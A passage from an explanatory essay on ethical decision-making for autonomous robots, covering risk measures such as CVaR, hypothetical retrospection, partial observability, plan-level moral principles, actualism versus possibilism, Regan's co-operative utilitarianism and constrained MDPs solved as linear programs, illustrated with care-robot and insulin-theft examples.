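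Hansson also objects that the average leaves out consent and justice. If Hal steals, his own chance of survival rises from 0.16 to 0.75, and Carla's falls from 1 to 0.75. The calculation sets his gain of 0.59 against her loss of 0.25, although she has not agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return. In an earlier paper (2003), Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A general permission to take a neighbour's spare insulin in an emergency might qualify, since Carla could be the next to lose hers, but a single theft that benefits only Hal would not.

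Hansson also objects that people rarely use expected-utility reasoning after an accident. Companies seldom defend a fatal accident by arguing that the policy behind it was beneficial overall, and investigators ask how to prevent the next accident, not whether the risk was worth taking. This objection is weaker than the other two, because companies have their own reasons to avoid that defence, and a utilitarian would also want investigators to look for ways to reduce future risk.

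### Four rules, four routes

Several alternatives give more weight to bad outcomes. Let R be the utility that a policy ends up producing, which is uncertain in advance.

- The worst-case rule ranks policies by the essential infimum of R, the largest number that R has zero probability of falling below.
- A probability bound admits only policies with P(R < b) ≤ α, where b marks a bad outcome and α is the accepted risk. The agent then maximises expected utility among the policies that remain.
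- Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of R over the worst share α of cases.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which trains a walking robot, gives the exact formula for the last of these:

CVaR_α(R) = sup over η of E[ η − max(η − R, 0) / α ]

The number η is a cut-off. The formula divides the average shortfall below η by α and subtracts the result from η. The best choice of η is the highest utility among the worst fraction α of cases.

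To see how the rules differ, suppose the care robot has two more routes besides the ward and the long way round. One is a ramp, which saves some time, but the robot may tip over onto someone there. The other is a back corridor, where it may be briefly delayed. In this example, an outcome is bad if its utility is below 0, the accepted risk is 0.05, and CVaR averages over the worst 10% of cases.

| Route | Utilities and probabilities | Expected utility | Worst case | P(R < 0) | CVaR, worst 10% |
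|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 10 (0.9) or −20 (0.1) | 7 | −20 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Ramp | 7 (0.98) or −40 (0.02) | 6.06 | −40 | 0.02 | −2.4 |
| Corridor | 5 (0.98) or 3 (0.02) | 4.96 | 3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Long way | 4 (certain) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each rule selects a different route. The ward has the highest expected utility. The probability bound excludes the ward, which leaves the ramp with the highest expected utility. The corridor has the best CVaR, and the long way has the best worst case.

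The worst-case rule rejects the corridor because of a small delay, and would reject it even if the delay had a probability of one in a million. The probability bound ignores how bad an accident is, so the ramp would satisfy it even if tipping over lowered utility by 4,000. CVaR accounts for both probability and severity. It also implies a probability bound, because if the average utility over the worst share α of outcomes is at least b, then the probability of a utility below b is at most α.

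But CVaR depends heavily on α. It equals the expected value when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. In the insulin case, stealing has the higher CVaR when α is above 0.5, and waiting does when it is below. Designers cannot derive a value for α from utilitarianism.

None of these measures answers the objection about consent and justice. According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), most standard risk measures are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probabilities of the different values of R. If we swapped Hal and Carla in every outcome, so that Carla took the risk for herself and Hal bore the loss, the total utilities and their probabilities would stay the same, and so would every measure in the table.

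Risk measures also complicate planning over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the expectation and the worst case are the only coherent law-invariant risk measures that one can calculate step by step, as in the Bellman equation. Coherence requires, among other conditions, that the risk of two combined gambles never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is coherent, but a designer who uses it gives up the simple step-by-step calculation.

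### Judging a choice from each possible future

Hansson's own proposal, hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine each way a decision could turn out and ask whether one could still defend it, given only what the agent knew at the time. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. No fire breaks out, but the owner can still defend the purchase, because a fire was possible and the alarm would have saved lives. Similarly, someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms but still have decided correctly. Hansson recommends choosing an option that is morally acceptable when looking back from every possible outcome. If there is none, Hansson recommends the option whose most serious moral violation, across all outcomes, is the least serious.

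Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for single decisions in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), and their 2025 paper extends it to policies.

1. List every history that each policy can lead to, with its probability. Waiting has three: Hal survives both hours (0.16), dies in the second (0.24) or dies in the first (0.6). Stealing has the four outcomes in the table above.
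2. For each history, form an argument that it was right to follow the policy, even though it led to this history with this probability.
3. Compare the arguments for different policies in pairs, using two questions. For utilitarianism these are "Did my history have more utility than yours?" and "Did my policy have more expected utility than yours?" If both answers are yes, the first argument attacks the second.
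4. Give each policy a non-acceptability score, which is the probability of ending in a history whose argument comes under attack. Choose the policy with the lowest score.

Because of the second question, the method does not count bad luck against an action. If Hal steals and dies anyway, waiting might have turned out better, but it had the lower expected utility, so no argument for waiting can attack that history. The argument from "both live" does attack both histories in which Hal waits and dies. Waiting therefore scores 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84 and stealing scores 0.

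Kolker and colleagues then add a rule against stealing and rank it equally with utilitarianism. Every history of stealing breaks the rule and no history of waiting does, so all four arguments for stealing come under attack. Stealing now scores 1, and the method recommends waiting.

The formula printed in the 2025 paper instead multiplies each probability by the number of attacks, although the paper's own worked example adds up the probabilities. Under the printed formula, stealing would score 3 because each of its arguments faces three attackers. The formula is seriously flawed because a modeller could change the result by dividing "both live" into four variants, according to when Carla notices the theft. The score for waiting would then rise from 0.84 to 3.36 and stealing would win, even though nothing morally important had changed.

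### The insulin experiment

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a longer version of the dilemma. The new insulin arrives after 200 minutes, and Hal dies with probability 0.6 in every ten-minute step without insulin, so if he waits, his chance of surviving is about one in 90 million. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. If he steals from her, Carla dies with probability 0.1 per step. Hal can leave her a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, or a small sum, which has a 0.1 chance. The planner treated Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as two separate moral theories.

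| What counts | Policy chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Welfare, plus a rule against stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

The model has 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second. Kolker and colleagues expect the algorithm's running time and memory use to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and recommend it only for small problems.

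The score of 0.109 seems to be above zero because Carla may die after Hal steals the insulin, though *Formalising utilitarian ethics for autonomous machines* suggests it is because Hal may steal the insulin and still die. In the paper's own results, the same policy scores 0 when Hal's welfare comes first, so none of the attacks can come from Hal's welfare. The score also matches the probability that Hal completes the theft and Carla then dies. Hal completes the theft if he avoids arrest and survives two steps, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then dies during the next 18 steps in 85% of cases, which gives 0.128 × 0.85, or about 0.109.

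The same arithmetic explains the other scores. The rule against stealing adds 0.128, the probability of a theft, giving 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237. With the large payment, only the 30% of thefts that remain uncompensated break the milder rule, so the score is 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147. (The paper labels this run as ranking Carla's welfare below Hal's, but the score fits equal ranking, so the label may be a misprint.) Hal waited in the two-hour version but steals here despite the rule, because most attempts end in arrest or death before any theft takes place. The rule therefore counts against only a small share of the outcomes.

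### Does retrospection answer the objections?

When utilitarianism is the only theory, the method selects exactly the policies that maximise expected utility. No argument can attack such a policy, because the attacker would need a higher expected utility. Every other policy comes under attack, because its average can only be lower if at least one of its outcomes is worse than some outcome of the best policy. The method therefore gives a utilitarian no protection against a wide spread of outcomes. It makes the same choice as maximising expected utility, but it can also supply reasons for that choice, which may help when someone asks the machine to explain itself.

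It better accounts for how risk is distributed among people, because a designer can treat each person's welfare as a separate theory. Carla's complaint then appears as a score of 0.109 instead of being hidden in a single total. Whether that complaint changes the decision depends mostly on the ranking, which Kolker and colleagues leave to the owners, regulators and other people affected.

The score also depends on how likely a justified complaint is, not on how serious it is. This departs from Hansson, who compares degrees of violation. The 2023 paper gives the example of a library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 but would require misusing other students' borrowing data. When utilitarianism and a data-protection rule are ranked equally, Kolker and colleagues find that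 recommending the book has an acceptability of 0 and staying silent has 0.3, so the system stays silent. It would do so even if passing the test saved the student's life. An option certain to break an equally ranked rule loses to any option that breaks no rule and has some chance of the best outcome, so in such cases equal ranking works much like a hard constraint.

### When the robot cannot see the full state

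An MDP assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. A real care robot may not know whether someone is standing behind a door. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot then keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' theorem:

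b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the states s that the robot might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A policy now assigns actions to beliefs instead of states. The Bellman equation still holds with beliefs in place of states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

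Jill's problem is a small POMDP whose hidden state is which drug is the cure. Suppose she can run a test that identifies the cure 90% of the time. If the result is B, her probability that B is the cure rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and prescribing B has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. This is still less than drug A's 90, so she should prescribe A whatever the result, and the test on its own does not help her. A robot that treated the most probable state as certain would prescribe B after that result.

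Two independent tests are worth having. Both identify the right drug with probability 0.81 and the wrong one with probability 0.01. If Jill prescribes the drug they indicate when their results match and drug A otherwise, her expected utility is 0.81 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 + 0.18 × 90 = 96.2. The best plan may therefore begin with an action that only provides information.

One can also apply risk measures to such problems. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses CVaR and points out that value-at-risk, the highest utility within a chosen worst share of cases, does not show how bad those cases get. If Jill prescribes B after one favourable test, John dies with probability 0.1. Value-at-risk at the 20% level is still 100, the same as for a certain cure. CVaR at that level, the average utility over the worst 20% of cases, is 0 because half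 of those cases are deaths and half are cures.

Partial observability also means that a proof of optimality should compare Jill's policy only with others that rely on the same tests. Someone who could see the hidden state would always prescribe the cure and get 100, but no policy available to Jill can guarantee that.

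## When is the best next action not part of the best plan?

Suppose the care robot can either charge its battery or answer a call from another patient before it sets out with the medicine. Charging is worth 0 in itself, but it leaves both routes open. Answering the call is worth 3 straight away, but it drains the battery so much that the robot can only deliver the medicine late.

| First action | Utility now | Best delivery afterwards | Total |
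|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | shortcut, worth 7 | 7 |
| Answer the call | 3 | late delivery, worth 2 | 5 |

A robot that looks only one step ahead compares 3 units for answering the call with 0 for charging, so it answers the call and ends with a total of 5. The best plan is to charge and then take the shortcut, for a total of 7. By answering the call, the robot gains 3 units now but gives up 5 later.

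Looking one step ahead is good enough when actions do not affect what the robot can do next, or when the immediate advantage outweighs the later loss. If the call were worth more than 5, the robot ought to answer it.

### Working backwards

The Bellman equation closes the gap by adding the best achievable value of the next state to the immediate utility of each action. The calculation starts at the end:

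V⋆(charged) = max(7, 4) = 7

V⋆(after the call) = 2

V⋆(start) = max(0 + 7, 3 + 2) = 7

The robot can now choose one action at a time again, as long as it picks the action with the highest sum. This gives the best policy overall because, in a task with a fixed number of steps, any other policy can be changed into the robot's without lowering its expected total utility. Replacing the other policy's last action with the robot's choice, in every state it might reach, cannot lower the total. Once that is done, the same is true of the second-last action, and so on back to the first. The other policy therefore cannot have been better than the robot's.

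This argument holds only under several conditions. The total utility must be the sum of the utilities of the steps, and the probabilities must depend only on the current state and action, so that the best continuation is the same however the robot got there. The task with the two doors fails this condition unless the state includes a memory. The robot must also know which state it is in, and there must be no limit on the run as a whole, such as a cap on total risk.

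In a task that may never end, choosing an action with the highest value at every step can still produce a bad plan. Suppose a robot can finish a job now, for a utility of 1, or wait, for a utility of 0, and then face the same choice again. The best achievable value is 1. The robot can still finish after waiting once, so the equation gives waiting the same value as finishing (0 + 1 = 1). A robot that always breaks this tie in favour of waiting will wait forever and get 0. If each step of delay multiplies later utility by 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.9 and the robot finishes at once.

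Discounting can also make the short-sighted choice the better one again. If the delivery counts for only a fraction γ of its utility because it comes later, charging is worth 7γ and answering the call is worth 3 + 2γ, so charging is better only if γ is above 0.6. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to well-being at all times would reject such a discount, even if it makes the mathematics easier.

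### Dead ends

An action can look harmless and still lead to a state in which every action is bad. Suppose a robot saves a minute, worth 1, by entering a narrow service corridor. Halfway along, it may meet a patient on a stretcher and have no room to turn round. It must then either push past, which hurts the patient (−20), or stay put, which blocks the way to the operating theatre (−30).

A robot that maximises expected utility needs no special rule for the corridor. The state with the stretcher has a value of −20, the less bad of the two options, and the equation uses this value to calculate the value of entering. If the robot meets a stretcher with probability p, entering is worth 1 − 20p, so the robot should enter only if p is below 0.05.

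Strict prohibitions cause more trouble. Suppose that the robot may neither hurt a patient nor block the theatre, and that it checks each action only when the action comes up. Entering the corridor breaks neither rule, so the robot may enter, and if it then meets a stretcher it has no permitted action left. To prevent this, the planner has to apply the prohibitions backwards:

1. Delete every forbidden action.
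2. Mark every unfinished state that has no actions left as a dead end.
3. Delete every action that could lead to a dead end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state still has an action and the robot uses only the remaining actions, it will never get stuck. It will also never enter the corridor, even if the chance of meeting a stretcher is one in a million.

Backward deletion cannot help if the starting state is a dead end. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, shows this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch that diverts it towards one other person. One of the paper's principles, named after Asimov's first law of robotics, works like the harm avoidance that left the fire robot with no permissible plan. Under it, the bystander has no permissible plan either,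 because pulling the switch causes an avoidable death and doing nothing allows five.

### Judging whole plans

Lindner and colleagues wanted to extend ethical principles from single acts to plans. They argue that if we judged every action in isolation, utilitarianism would forbid an action that temporarily lowers utility, even when it is necessary for a large gain later. A careful act utilitarian would reply that an act's consequences include everything that follows from it, so a robot is right to charge if that makes the later gain possible. But what follows from charging depends on what the robot does next, so we have to consider a whole plan to work out the consequences.

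In their model, a state is a list of facts, such as "the five people are alive", and each fact has a utility. As in Limarga and colleagues' rule, outcomes don't depend on chance and only the final state matters. A plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in that state, and utilitarianism permits the plan if and only if no reachable state has a higher sum. In the trolley problem, the five people's survival counts as 5 and their death as −5, while the one person's survival counts as 1 and their death as −1. Pulling the switch gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must pull it.

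In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The totals are again 4 and −4, so the utilitarian principle requires the push. The model also assigns −1 to the push itself, but this number does not affect the result because the principle counts only the facts at the end. In an earlier version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues call their reading act-utilitarian and note that it does not distinguish between doing and allowing.

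| Principle | What it requires of a plan | Pull the switch | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than the final one | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of the plan's actions would not remove any harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
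| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any of the harm | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No bad action, no bad aim or means, something good among the aims, and a positive total | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |

Only the final state counts, so the modeller has to make sure it records earlier benefits and harms. If it doesn't record that the call was answered, the 3 units for answering it are not counted. For harms, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

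The utilitarian comparison also covers states in which the robot fails at its assigned task. If the best reachable state is one of those, every plan that completes the task is impermissible.

The last column of the table gives the paper's main mathematical results. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and all known methods for them take exponential time in the worst case. Co-NP-complete problems are probably easier. For these, a violation is quick to prove once someone has found it, although finding it may take a very long time.

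The proof for utilitarianism starts with any planning task and adds two new facts worth 1 each, with everything else worth 0. The robot can make the first fact true at any time, but it can make the second true only after reaching the original task's goal. A plan that makes only the first fact true has utility 1. It is permissible unless the robot could get 2, which is possible exactly when the original task has a solution. Checking this one-action plan is therefore as hard as finding out whether an arbitrary planning task can be solved. A deontological check only has to look at the one action.

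This result is consistent with the ease of checking the Bellman equation, which took 80 comparisons in a model with 20 states. That count depends on the number of states, while the theorem measures difficulty by the length of the task's description. A description with 40 yes-or-no facts is short but covers 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and many practical tasks have a structure that makes them much easier.

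### Should you start what you will not finish?

Comparing whole plans assumes that the agent will carry them out. The standard counterexample comes from Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes the comments, the student will get no job. She is able to write them, but if she agrees, she will put it off until it is too late.

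The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main answers. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

Both answers correspond to quantities that a computer can calculate. The first is the value of an action if the best policy follows it, and the second is its value if the agent's real policy π follows it:

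Q⋆(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + V⋆(s′) ]

Q(s, a, π) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s′) + V(s′, π) ]

Possibilists choose the action with the highest Q⋆, and actualists choose the one with the highest Q under π. Suppose the professor's three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. Suppose also that separate software chooses the care robot's route and always sends it the long way round.

| Agent and action | Value if the best policy follows | Value if the real policy follows |
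|---|---|---|
| Professor agrees | 10 | 0 |
| Professor declines | 6 | 6 |
| Robot charges | 7 | 4 |
| Robot answers the call | 5 | 5 |

The robot's case has the three features that PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* finds in every case of this kind. The agent could do something well, do it badly or leave it alone. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly would be worst. And if the agent did it at all, it would do it badly.

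Critics object that following possibilism can lead to the worst outcome. It implies that the professor ought to agree, however terrible the results of her delay would be, yet a friend who knows her habits would surely advise her to decline. Possibilists answer that the friend also has to do the best they can, which may mean giving false advice. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should say "turn left", even though the child ought to turn right. Possibilists can add that the professor has a conditional duty to decline *given* that she will not write the comments.

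Critics of actualism object that it excuses people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty merely by being unreliable. The encyclopedia gives the case of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill and the three drugs, defended both answers with Robert Pargetter. They argued that the professor ought to agree and write the comments if the question is whether to do both, but ought to decline if the question is only whether to agree. Their view requires rejecting the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also gives a robot two instructions that it cannot follow together.

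Another group, the securitists, count a future act as an option only if the agent can secure it now. On this view, the professor should agree if a firm decision today would make her write the comments tomorrow, and decline if no decision today would. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought", which takes the agent's shortcomings into account and can recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. According to the encyclopedia, there is no consensus about which view is right.

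The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for those who think freedom requires an open future. If there is only a probability p that she will write the comments, agreeing has an expected utility of 10p, which is more than 6 only if p is above 0.6.

For a machine, the dispute often has a practical solution that isn't available to the professor. Charging is worth only 4 under the robot's real policy because the robot would make the mistake of not taking the shortcut in a later state. If the designers correct that choice, charging is worth 7 by both measures. In general, the two quantities are equal for an agent that would act optimally in every state, so actualists and possibilists agree about what such an agent should do.

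They disagree when the designers cannot change part of the robot's later behaviour, for example because another company supplies the route software. The robot then gets 5 if it answers the call and 4 if it charges, so its designers should program it to answer the call. A possibilist can accept this, because the designers are in the position of the professor's friend. To show that the robot will do well, one must therefore verify what it does after the action, as well as prove that the action has the highest Q⋆.

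### Two robots that must meet

Two agents can each make the best choice available and still miss a better plan. Suppose it takes two robots to lift a patient, and patients are waiting at sites A and B. The robots choose a site at the same time and cannot communicate.

| | Second robot goes to A | Second robot goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes to A | 10 | 0 |
| First robot goes to B | 0 | 6 |

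If both robots go to B, each has acted optimally given what the other did, since going to A alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. But if both had gone to A, the total would have been 10. Maximising expected utility does not remove the problem. A robot that thinks the other will go to A with probability q expects 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B, so it prefers B whenever q is below 0.375. If both robots' estimates are below that threshold, both will go to B, and each will see the other do what it expected.

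Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) uses the same numbers for two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not. Regan argues that utilitarians have two separate intuitions. One is that each individual should produce the best consequences possible in their own circumstances, and the other is that any group should do the same in its circumstances. Act utilitarianism guarantees only the first. Everyone can satisfy the theory in the best pattern of actions, where nobody can improve the outcome alone, but they can also satisfy it in worse patterns, so Regan calls it "indeterminate". He finds the same problem in more familiar cases, such as paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage.

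Regan accepts that both robots should go to A, but denies that act utilitarianism implies it. If the second robot goes to B for whatever reason, then under act utilitarianism the first should go to B as well. Requiring two robots in the same position to do the same thing does not help. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Under the best rule that treats them alike, both push, which is worse than only one pushing.

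Regan shows that trying to solve the problem by giving each robot a share of the credit for what the group achieves can make matters worse. Suppose that 60 out of 100 agents must take part to produce a benefit of 50, that 59 are already doing so, and that an agent who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. The sixtieth agent's share would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so it stays out and the group loses the whole 50.

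Regan proves that the fault lies in the form of the theory. He calls a theory *adaptable* if those who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best results possible for them as a group, given what everyone else does. No theory that judges only which acts people perform can be adaptable. The two robots show why, if we assume that each robot can always satisfy the theory in some way:

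1. Suppose that the first robot goes to B. If the second satisfied the theory by going to A, the result would be 0, although it could have produced 6 by going to B. An adaptable theory cannot allow that, so the second robot must satisfy it by going to B.
2. By the same reasoning, the first robot satisfies the theory by going to B when the second does.
3. If both go to B, both therefore satisfy the theory, but they produce 6 when they could have produced 10. The theory is not adaptable.

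Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also constrains what agents believe and are willing to do. Each agent should be ready to co-operate, identify the others who are willing and able to do so, and find out how the rest will behave. It should then work out the best plan for the co-operators and do its part. If both robots satisfy these requirements, they go to A. If one has a fault and is heading for B, the other is the only co-operator, and its best plan is to go to B too. When two working robots both go to B, at least one has made a mistake, such as taking the other for a non-co-operator.

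Identifying the co-operators is the hardest part. Each robot has to judge whether the other is willing, understands the situation, has judged the first robot correctly, and so on. In Regan's first attempt at a procedure, each agent checks only that the other is willing. If the second robot is willing but miscalculates the best plan and goes to B, the first goes to A and the result is 0, even though the first followed the procedure. Adding a step to catch such mistakes does not solve the problem, because an agent can make a mistake in that step too. Regan eventually constructs a procedure with finitely many steps and proves that it is adaptable. He admits that it would be very difficult to apply in most cases, and offers it only to show that an adaptable theory is logically possible.

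It is easier to let one planner control both robots. The planner treats them as a single agent with four joint actions and picks the one worth 10. This takes much more computation as the group grows, since ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions at every step. If each robot plans for itself instead, proving that each policy is optimal given the others does not prove that the group's policy is optimal.

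Regan also treats one person at different times as several agents who have to co-ordinate. Professor Procrastinate's problem then resembles the robots' problem, since her present self has to rely on her future self. But her future self will know whether she agreed, whereas neither robot knows where the other is going. If the second robot could see the first one's choice before moving, it would follow the first to either site, and the first robot, working backwards, would go to A. A single robot's successive choices have this form if it knows its current state, which is why the Bellman equation works for one robot but not for two that plan separately and move at the same time.

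## How are hard safety limits combined with maximising the good?

Utility ranks plans by degree, while a safety limit divides them into those that meet it and those that do not. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, build a general model of regulated machines on this difference. They treat norms as conditions to satisfy and values as quantities to maximise. The norms mark out an acceptable region, AR, which is a set of pairs of states and actions, and the machine picks the best action inside it:

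a⋆(s) = arg max over a of v(s, a), subject to (s, a) in AR

Here v(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. A pure consequentialist forbids no state-action pairs, so its acceptable region contains all of them. For a pure rule-follower, v is zero everywhere, so all acceptable actions are equally good. Designers also have to decide how to treat cases that no rule mentions. If everything not forbidden is acceptable, a care robot may use a new lift straight away, but if only explicitly permitted actions are acceptable, it can't use the lift until a rule permits it.

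This formula applies to each pair of state and action separately, so it can express "never enter the ward" but not "at most a 5% risk of collision", which is a limit on the policy as a whole.

### What a limit can require

| Limit | What it requires of a policy | Example for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never possible | No run that can happen breaks the rule | No possible run includes a collision |
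| Probability zero | The runs that break the rule have a total probability of 0 | The probability of waiting at a door for ever is 0 |
| Bounded probability | The probability of breaking the rule, measured from the start, stays within a bound | A collision has a probability of at most 0.05 per trip |
| Bounded expected cost | The average total cost stays within a bound | There are at most 0.05 collisions per trip on average |
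| Bound from every state | The bound holds afresh in each state the robot may reach | Wherever the robot is, the remaining risk is at most 0.05 |

If the model has finitely many states, requiring that collisions be impossible is the same as requiring that they have probability zero. A collision happens after a finite number of steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. The two limits differ for runs that go on for ever. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.5 each time the robot tries it. The robot could fail every time and stay stuck, but the probability of n failures in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The robot may therefore use the door under a rule that getting stuck must have probability zero, but not under a rule that it must be impossible.

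A bound on the expected number of collisions differs from a bound on the probability of a collision when one trip can include several. A robot that hits nobody on 99% of its trips and ten people on each of the others has a collision probability of 0.01 per trip but an expected number of 0.1. It meets a bound of 0.05 on the probability but breaks the same bound on the expected number. A robot that meets a bound on the expected number always meets the same bound on the probability, because the expected number of collisions is never lower than the probability of at least one.

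A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost even though many individual runs exceed it. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a bound on the expected average cost with the requirement that the actual long-run average stay within the bound with probability one. Suppose a robot tosses a coin on its first day to choose between two routines, one with no near misses and one with ten a day, and then follows that routine permanently. The expected average is five a day, which meets a limit of five, but half of all such robots will average ten.

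Limits that apply separately to every step are the easiest to combine with maximising the good. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a feasible problem of this kind is equivalent to an unconstrained one. If a collision must never be possible, the planner can work backwards from the dead ends and delete the actions that could lead to them, as it did for the service corridor. Bounds on probability and expected cost need a different method.

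### The constrained problem as a linear program

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more costs and an upper bound on the expected total of each. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected total cost is the probability of a collision. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the same model as an MDP with several reward functions, one to maximise and the rest to restrict the policy, and suggests that most practical problems are easiest to specify this way.

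The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to work out how often the robot should take each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s. The problem is then:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s′, a) = d(s′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a), for every state s′ in which the robot still has to act
- Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a) ≤ B
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

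R(s, a) and C(s, a) are the expected reward and cost of action a in state s, d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and B is the bound. The first condition requires the robot to act in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. All the expressions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The earlier model with 20 states and over a trillion deterministic policies needs only 80 unknowns. The resulting policy chooses a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s.

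For the care robot, let x be the frequency of the shortcut and y that of the long way. If the probability of a collision may be at most 0.05, the program is:

maximise 7x + 4y, subject to x + y = 1 and 0.1x ≤ 0.05

The solution is x = y = 0.5, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two routes. This gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 and a collision probability of exactly 0.05. Without the coin, the robot would have to take the long route every time, for a utility of 4, because always taking the shortcut would break the limit.

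Even in a large model, the robot needs to choose its action by lottery in at most one state if there is a single bound on cost, and in at most k states if there are k bounds. A linear program with an optimum has one at a corner of its feasible set, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as equations and bounds. Each state that the robot visits needs one positive unknown, so each bound allows at most one more.

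### Tossing a coin over risk to people

Many engineers dislike randomised policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that machines must be predictable and trustworthy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) requires deterministic policies because they are easier to explain.

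The people in the ward can also object that once the coin has come up for the shortcut, the risk of a collision on that trip is 0.1, twice the limit. The robot knows how the coin landed and could still go the other way. The figure of 0.1 also depends on when it is calculated, since it averages over trips when somebody steps into the robot's path and trips when nobody does, but the robot cannot know in advance which kind of trip it will be.

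This complaint would still apply if the robot were predictable. Suppose it takes the shortcut on odd-numbered trips and the long way on even-numbered ones. Its choices are no longer random and its averages are still 5.5 and 0.05, but every odd-numbered trip has a risk of 0.1. It matters more whether the limit is meant to protect people on each trip or to keep down the number of collisions over a year. Flipping a coin and alternating routes are equally good for limiting the yearly number. If the limit has to hold on each trip once the route is known, the robot may do neither, and the best it can achieve is 4.

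Ruling out lotteries also makes the computation harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* explains that a computer can efficiently find the best lottery under an expected-cost limit, but that finding the best deterministic policy is much harder. It provides a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close as one likes to the deterministic optimum. Rounding the lottery to its most likely action can break the limit. With a bound of 0.06, the care robot's linear program gives the shortcut a probability of 0.6, so a designer who kept only the more likely action would send the robot through the ward every time, at a risk of 0.1.

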